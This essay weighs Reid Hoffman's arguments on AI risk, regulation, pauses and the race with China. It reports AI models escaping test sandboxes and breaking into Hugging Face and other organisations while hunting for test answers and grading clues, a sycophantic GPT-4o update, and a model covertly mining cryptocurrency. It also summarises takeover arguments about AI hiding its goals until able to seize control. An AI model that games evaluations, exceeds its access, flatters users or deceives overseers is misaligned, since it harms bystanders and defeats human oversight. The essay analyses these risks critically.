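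In the conversation with Raskin that the Center for Humane Technology republished, Hoffman said that a vaccine given to a million people might harm five of them and keep 5,000 others alive. His reasoning is sound, and a rule against ever harming anyone would lead to many deaths. Vaccine trials also miss very rare side effects, so health agencies keep monitoring vaccines after approval. But vaccine makers must first show regulators that their product works, and the American government runs a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines. AI developers can usually release a chatbot without showing regulators that it works, and its users have no equivalent compensation programme.

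The vaccine figures are also of a kind that researchers can measure, although Hoffman's were only illustrative. On suicide, he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had prevented more deaths than it had caused, which may be true but is a guess. Raskin replied that only the companies could check, and that they have a reason not to, because whatever they find could make them liable. (Raskin disclosed that his side had provided expert witnesses in lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides.) The harm could also go unnoticed without anyone concealing it. If a chatbot made depression worse for 1,200 people a week, those cases would be hard to pick out among the millions of people who are depressed anyway.

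Hoffman wants companies to provide audited answers, which would help here, and he said he and Raskin "1000% agree" on the need for disclosure. Raskin added that outside researchers need access and that companies should not choose how to frame the questions, since small changes in a statistic can make a problem look large or small. Hoffman's vaccine comparison depends on similar disclosure, because weighing the five against the 5,000 requires counting both.

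### When correction works

Correcting a product after release works well if people notice the fault, the damage is limited and reversible, and the developer has a reason to act. Car crashes were easy to notice and each harmed few people, but deaths could not be reversed and manufacturers had too little reason to change.

OpenAI had better conditions for correcting a mistake in April 2025. On the 25th, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. People posted absurd examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The model ran on the company's own servers, so OpenAI could switch everyone back to the earlier version, and the embarrassment gave it a strong reason to act quickly.

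The correction was fast once it began, but it could have come before release. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Restoring the old model couldn't undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer, since users would have posted fewer embarrassing screenshots of it and, as Sharma and colleagues' work on user ratings suggests, people may reward it.

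### Harm before release

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were its own.

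The models had been taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, explain that the models were looking for answers to the test and clues about how OpenAI would grade them. Nobody was monitoring them, and they had as much time and computing power as they needed to keep trying.

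Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The safeguards that come with released models were off, which Anthropic describes as standard for such tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others.

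These cases don't fit Hoffman's loop well because the harm came before release. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. Unlike someone who takes a vaccine, it had not accepted a small risk in return for a useful product. Anthropic was also slow to notice what its models had done and had to go back through old records to find it. The damage appears to have been limited, but not because of anything the developers had planned.

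A company that skipped the tests would know less about what it was releasing, so the incidents are not an argument against testing. They do count against Hoffman's advice to concentrate on the application layer, since there was no application to regulate. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must also cover how companies develop and test AI. They add that better isolation would have helped, but that no sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) is perfectly secure. Hoffman could accept that conclusion about the law under his own rule about critical large errors. He has already moved some way towards it in *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026), which applauds a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. That is a stronger check than the companies' "own auditors", whom he had suggested at the Council.

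### The release pause and the state laws

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This arguably fits the idea of a compass, since the company changed pace in response to a danger. But it also suggests that Anthropic does not want to learn about this danger through release. If a criminal uses a powerful model to steal data, improving the filter afterward won't undo the theft.

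Hoffman would be quick to point out that the pause does harm by delaying useful tools. He told the Council that any suffering before a medical assistant reaches every phone "is all on us" for not building it sooner. The pause does less harm than a general halt would, because it applies only to new frontier models and people can keep using the existing ones.

Anthropic's pause was voluntary, and the company can end it. Several American states have turned parts of Hoffman's programme into law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes California's law, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will also require frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. These frameworks are close to the safety plans Hoffman asked for,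 though he would have let companies keep theirs confidential. Illinois goes furthest on audits. Its law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

New York's law matches Hoffman's proposal less closely on penalties. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine also doesn't rise with the number of people harmed, as Hoffman's charges would.

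The laws also don't require much of the counting that he and Raskin wanted. California's law chiefly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers the risks of models that companies use internally, which partly achieves what MacCarthy and Beier want. But a chatbot that harmed 1,200 people a week, one at a time and in different places, could fall outside that definition, and its developer might never have to report the harm.

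## Extinction fears, pauses and the race with China

Hoffman's answers on human extinction and on halting AI come from *Superagency* and his other interviews and essays. Only his case for an American lead in AI comes partly from the broadcast.

### The doomer argument

The best-known version of the doomer argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing down its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and invented contraception. An AI system could likewise end up with goals that fit its developers' wishes in training but stop fitting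 them once it has more options.

Whatever those goals are, the system could pursue them better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes people at almost every mental task, would therefore have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take control. People would die because it had another use for the land and energy that keep them alive, even if it didn't hate them.

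Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity gets only one try. Developers can test weaker systems, but they cannot safely recreate the conditions in which a system is first able to overpower everyone. If that system has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to release a better version. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race by treaty.

Having only one try is the most serious problem for Hoffman, because iterative deployment works only if people survive the mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares are less persuasive when they treat disaster as close to certain. Suppose four things have to happen: superintelligence arrives, its goals diverge from what people want, it tries to take control, and it succeeds. If each step has a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 13%. The estimate could reasonably be lower, since AI systems learn from human writing and researchers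 may get better at detecting bad goals. But 13% would still be an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's life.

Raskin is more worried about speed. "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI," he said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. That would leave less time to notice and fix problems.

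In September 2026 these fears became front-page news. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) writes that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Franzen finds it more likely that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people.

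These estimates are judgements, and nobody has a good way to check them. In January 2025, Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that academics who find the scale of AI frightening don't fully understand how that scale works. The estimates weaken that claim, because Coxon and Hubinger had worked inside the companies that build AI.

### Hoffman's summary

When the Council's host asked Hoffman to make the doomer case, he said that AI systems will become much smarter than people, and that either some people will then use them against others or the systems will see no reason to keep "semi-stupid monkeys" around. He added that AI runs much faster than a brain, and that humans, as the cleverest species, have reordered the world to suit themselves.

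This is a fair sketch of the conclusion, but it leaves out the reasons for expecting AI to have the wrong goals, and the claim that people would have only one try at getting them right. Without those reasons the fear sounds like a film plot, and Hoffman called it "the Terminator robot scenario" in Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*.

Hoffman told the Council it was "not at all clear" that anyone will get to superintelligence. A few days earlier, he had told the Associated Press that some version of it already exists. He probably meant that AI already beats people at some tasks, which wouldn't be enough to support the doomer argument.

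Hoffman and Beato answer fears of extinction with their history of earlier scares about technology. They acknowledge the objection that AI is different because it may act on its own, but say that both pessimists and optimists are bad at predicting the future. That is true, but uncertainty is a poor reason for calm when extinction is a possible outcome. Past survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only look back on technologies that didn't kill everyone.

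### The drive to the airport

In January 2025 the Associated Press asked Hoffman about AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who regards the technology as a threat to humanity. Hoffman replied that he compares many risks with that of driving to the airport, and doesn't worry much if a risk is about that size (Liedtke, 2025, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*). If a risk could be existential, he said, more energy should go into protection and steering.

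At the American road death rate for 2024, there is roughly one death for every four million 20-mile drives. Hinton is worried about a risk several hundred thousand times larger, which would also fall on everyone at once. So the comparison is a sensible way to dismiss small risks but doesn't answer Hinton, and Hoffman more or less concedes that in his second sentence.

Hoffman was more direct in a late 2025 conversation with Raskin, which the Center for Humane Technology republished. He said the chance of the disaster Raskin feared was "above zero", but that nothing short of a massive asteroid on a collision course would justify a number like the 60% chance of extinction he attributed to Hinton.

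Hinton usually gives a lower figure in public than Hoffman's 60%. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Earlier that year he had said that his own view was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10% to 20% to allow for colleagues who worry less. Hoffman's 60% is therefore close to Hinton's unadjusted view but at least three times his considered estimate. A 60% estimate is also much easier to reject than a 10% one, and a 10% risk would be enough to justify most of what Hinton wants done.

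### Does AI lower the total risk?

Hoffman's most ambitious reply is that AI makes humanity safer overall. In a condensed version of a video interview, circulated in April 2025 as *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, he argues that people should look at all existential risks together. AI adds some chance of a superintelligence going out of control, but it could also help stop pandemics, limit climate change and deflect asteroids. He considers the overall effect a large improvement, even without perfect control.

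This is the right way to set up the question. Let *R* be the total of the other existential risks, *s* the share of them that AI would remove, and *A* the risk that AI adds. For small risks, AI lowers the total only if

*s* × *R* > *A*

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. If AI halved these risks, which total roughly 3.5%, it would remove about 1.8 percentage points. But Ord put the risk from AI itself at 1 in 10, so by his figures the total would still rise by about eight points. Even if AI eliminated all of these other risks, it would add more risk than it removed.

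Ord says his numbers are rough judgements that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Someone who thinks AI adds a 1% risk would get the opposite answer from the same formula. Hoffman's claim that AI improves humanity's chances "a lot" depends on a figure he hasn't given in any of these statements.

Of Hoffman's examples, pandemics matter most by Ord's estimates. Engineered pandemics make up about 3.3 of the 3.5 percentage points, while the risk from asteroids and comets is only one in a million, so using AI to deflect every asteroid would hardly change the total. Hoffman's claim therefore depends on whether AI makes engineered pandemics less likely. He allows that AI may make biological weapons easier to build, but thinks only AI can provide the defence. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, *s* could be negative.

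Hoffman's total also combines AI's protection with its danger, but the AI that spots an outbreak early or designs a vaccine may not be the AI that could take over. If developers can build the first without the second, society could have much of the protection without most of the danger.

### What a year's delay costs

The formula compares a world with AI to a world without it, but many of Hoffman's critics want AI later or built differently, so for them the relevant comparison is between faster and slower AI. Raskin, for example, says he wants the benefits of AI.

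If AI's protection would lower risk by 1.8 percentage points over a century, a year's delay gives up about 0.02 points. The delay would lower total risk if developers used the year to reduce the danger from AI by more than 0.02 points. If that danger is 10%, as Ord estimates, they would need to reduce it by about one part in 500, which seems a modest goal for a year of safety research.

Hoffman's better objection to delay is that AI could prevent ordinary suffering in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If we generously assume that AI would have prevented six million of those deaths, a year's delay would lose about 0.07% of the people alive today. Adding the lost protection, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to save more lives than it lost, counting only people already born.

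That is still a low bar for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%. If the risk is 0.1%, the delay would have to eliminate nearly all of the danger, and Hoffman would be right to press ahead. So a person can accept everything he says about the medical assistant and still favour a delay if they think the risk is large enough. The calculation also assumes that a delay would make AI safer, and Hoffman's remaining argument is that it wouldn't.

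### Who would stop

Hoffman has opposed pauses since the first prominent letter. *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he called halting AI development "foolish" and "anti-humanist" in September 2023. Two years later, he told Raskin that pause letters are "frankly dumb". He argued that the people who heed such a letter are those who care about humanity's interests, which leaves the technology to people who don't. He said the writers were under the illusion that 80% or more of developers would slow down at the same time, and he had competitors in America as well as China in mind.

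The record supports him on voluntary pauses. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, then unveiled his own AI company, xAI, that July.

But the signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies wouldn't. The October 2025 statement, which prompted the exchange with Raskin, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. If governments enforced the prohibition, it would bind careless developers as well as conscientious ones, so Hoffman's objection has to be that governments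 will never agree to it or that some will cheat.

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato object that global coordination is like "herding cats" that are armed and have different gods. Raskin replies that nobody has really tried. He suggests locking delegates from a hundred countries in a hotel for six weeks until they reach an agreement. He expects them to agree out of self-interest, and describes an Alibaba model that opened a hidden channel to the outside world during training and began mining cryptocurrency, which a Chinese leader would want no more than an American one would.

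Rivals have made deals like this before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and to let each other's inspectors check that they had. The treaty worked for decades, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Missiles are also easier to count than software, which anyone can copy.

The computers that train frontier models are harder to hide because they fill large data centres and use specialised chips that only a few companies can make. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training. Nobody has tried this between hostile governments, and it would become less reliable as developers learned to train dangerous models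 with fewer chips.

Hoffman's own views on computing power support the critics. He told the Council that DeepSeek had almost certainly relied on access to larger models and that training at scale still brought massive advantages. He told Raskin that computing power is the new oil. If he is right, inspectors would know to look for large amounts of computing power. A treaty would still be very difficult, and he and Beato treat that as a reason to pursue other approaches, but they have not shown that it is impossible.

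### American intelligence

If nobody will stop developing AI, Hoffman wants America to lead. On PBS, Isaacson read him a passage from *Superagency* about maintaining America's lead to infuse AI with democratic values and project influence abroad. Hoffman answered that Europeans had shaped the world for centuries because they were first to develop and adopt the technology of the Industrial Revolution. He said AI will have a similar effect, and he wants the leading country to be one that values individual autonomy and democratic decisions.

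His example to the Council was DeepSeek, whose own service reflects Chinese censorship. It would be a real loss if a billion people learned their history from a system that censors the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Hoffman is right to care who sets the standard. His European example is less reassuring than he makes it sound. European countries used much of their industrial power to rule people who had no vote. Industrializing first gave them influence, but their values at home didn't determine how they used it abroad. Hoffman told Raskin in late 2025 that he wasn't sure America was living up to its values.

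Raskin's objection is more basic. He told Hoffman that when people say America has to beat China, they imagine racing towards a weapon they can control, when "we haven't even demonstrated that we can control this thing yet". If the winner can't control the system, the winner's values matter little. A close race also makes control less likely, since a company that stops to fix a fault may fall behind.

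Hoffman replied that he also wants better control, though he called 100% control a chimera. He asked critics to accept that the race will happen and to suggest what would improve the odds within it. This is a useful challenge, and some answers, such as companies sharing safety research, don't require anyone to stop. But by asking critics to accept the race, he rules out the possibility that changing it is the best way to improve the odds.

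A lead in AI could help with safety if the leading country used the extra time for testing. A country a year ahead could test for six months and still finish first. Hoffman presents the lead as a source of influence and prosperity, and he doesn't say how much of it he would give up for safety.

### Pacing, steering and the hurricane

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, asked for something close to that trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on its risks can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had sped up drastically since about that summer. He said that progress would still seem fast.

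Hoffman responded in an essay on 16 September. He wrote, "There is genuine existential risk," and called Amodei's proposal, which also included coordinated government requirements, a serious attempt to reconcile leadership with safety. But he complained that it left out how ordinary Americans would benefit. He still rejected an absolute moratorium, arguing that it would shift power to "less accountable hands", including China's.

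This is more a change of emphasis than of belief. Hoffman had already said that the risk was above zero, and he still plays it down. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Reid Hoffman*, an index of his interviews with AI-assisted summaries, describes him as calling existential risk "way overblown" in recent appearances. A risk can be both real and overblown if, say, it is 1% and people are talking about 10%, but a 1% risk would still deserve much more than a paragraph of discussion.

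In the profile, Hoffman also says of the break-in at Hugging Face that an AI's failure to follow directions doesn't lead to existential risk, and he describes the models as pursuing what they were trying to accomplish. He is right that hacking a website is far less serious than ending humanity. But it is odd to find the break-in reassuring, because a system that breaks into other people's computers to complete its task is a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

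Amodei's approach fits Hoffman's views better than a moratorium does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Hoffman had similarly asked Raskin for ideas that would change the probabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the essay's proposals for legislation.

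On 7 December 2026, Hoffman told a Fortune conference that the next year would bring a "cyber hurricane", Lichtenberg reports. He said there was some chance that people would need to rewrite the internet to withstand AI, and that encryption would regularly need new algorithms as well as new keys. Lichtenberg writes that Hoffman still doesn't want anyone to slow down, but Hoffman's quoted words are narrower and concern prediction and not stopping work on cybersecurity.

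On that narrower reading, his statements from September and December are compatible. He opposes a halt, accepts some pacing and wants more effort on defence. But he also said that the encryption built into chips will take longest to replace because "hardware is slower and harder to fix". Defenders need time to replace hardware, and more computing power won't get new chips into every hospital and power station by next year. If he expects a hurricane, he has a reason to want the most capable hacking models to arrive later, whether or not the delay improves anyone's predictions.

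Hoffman prefers to call his position "steering." The profile quotes him describing recursive self-improvement as a curve in the road, where developers need to make alignment a little better. Drivers usually slow down for a curve, but Hoffman has not yet said what he would have to see before slowing AI development.
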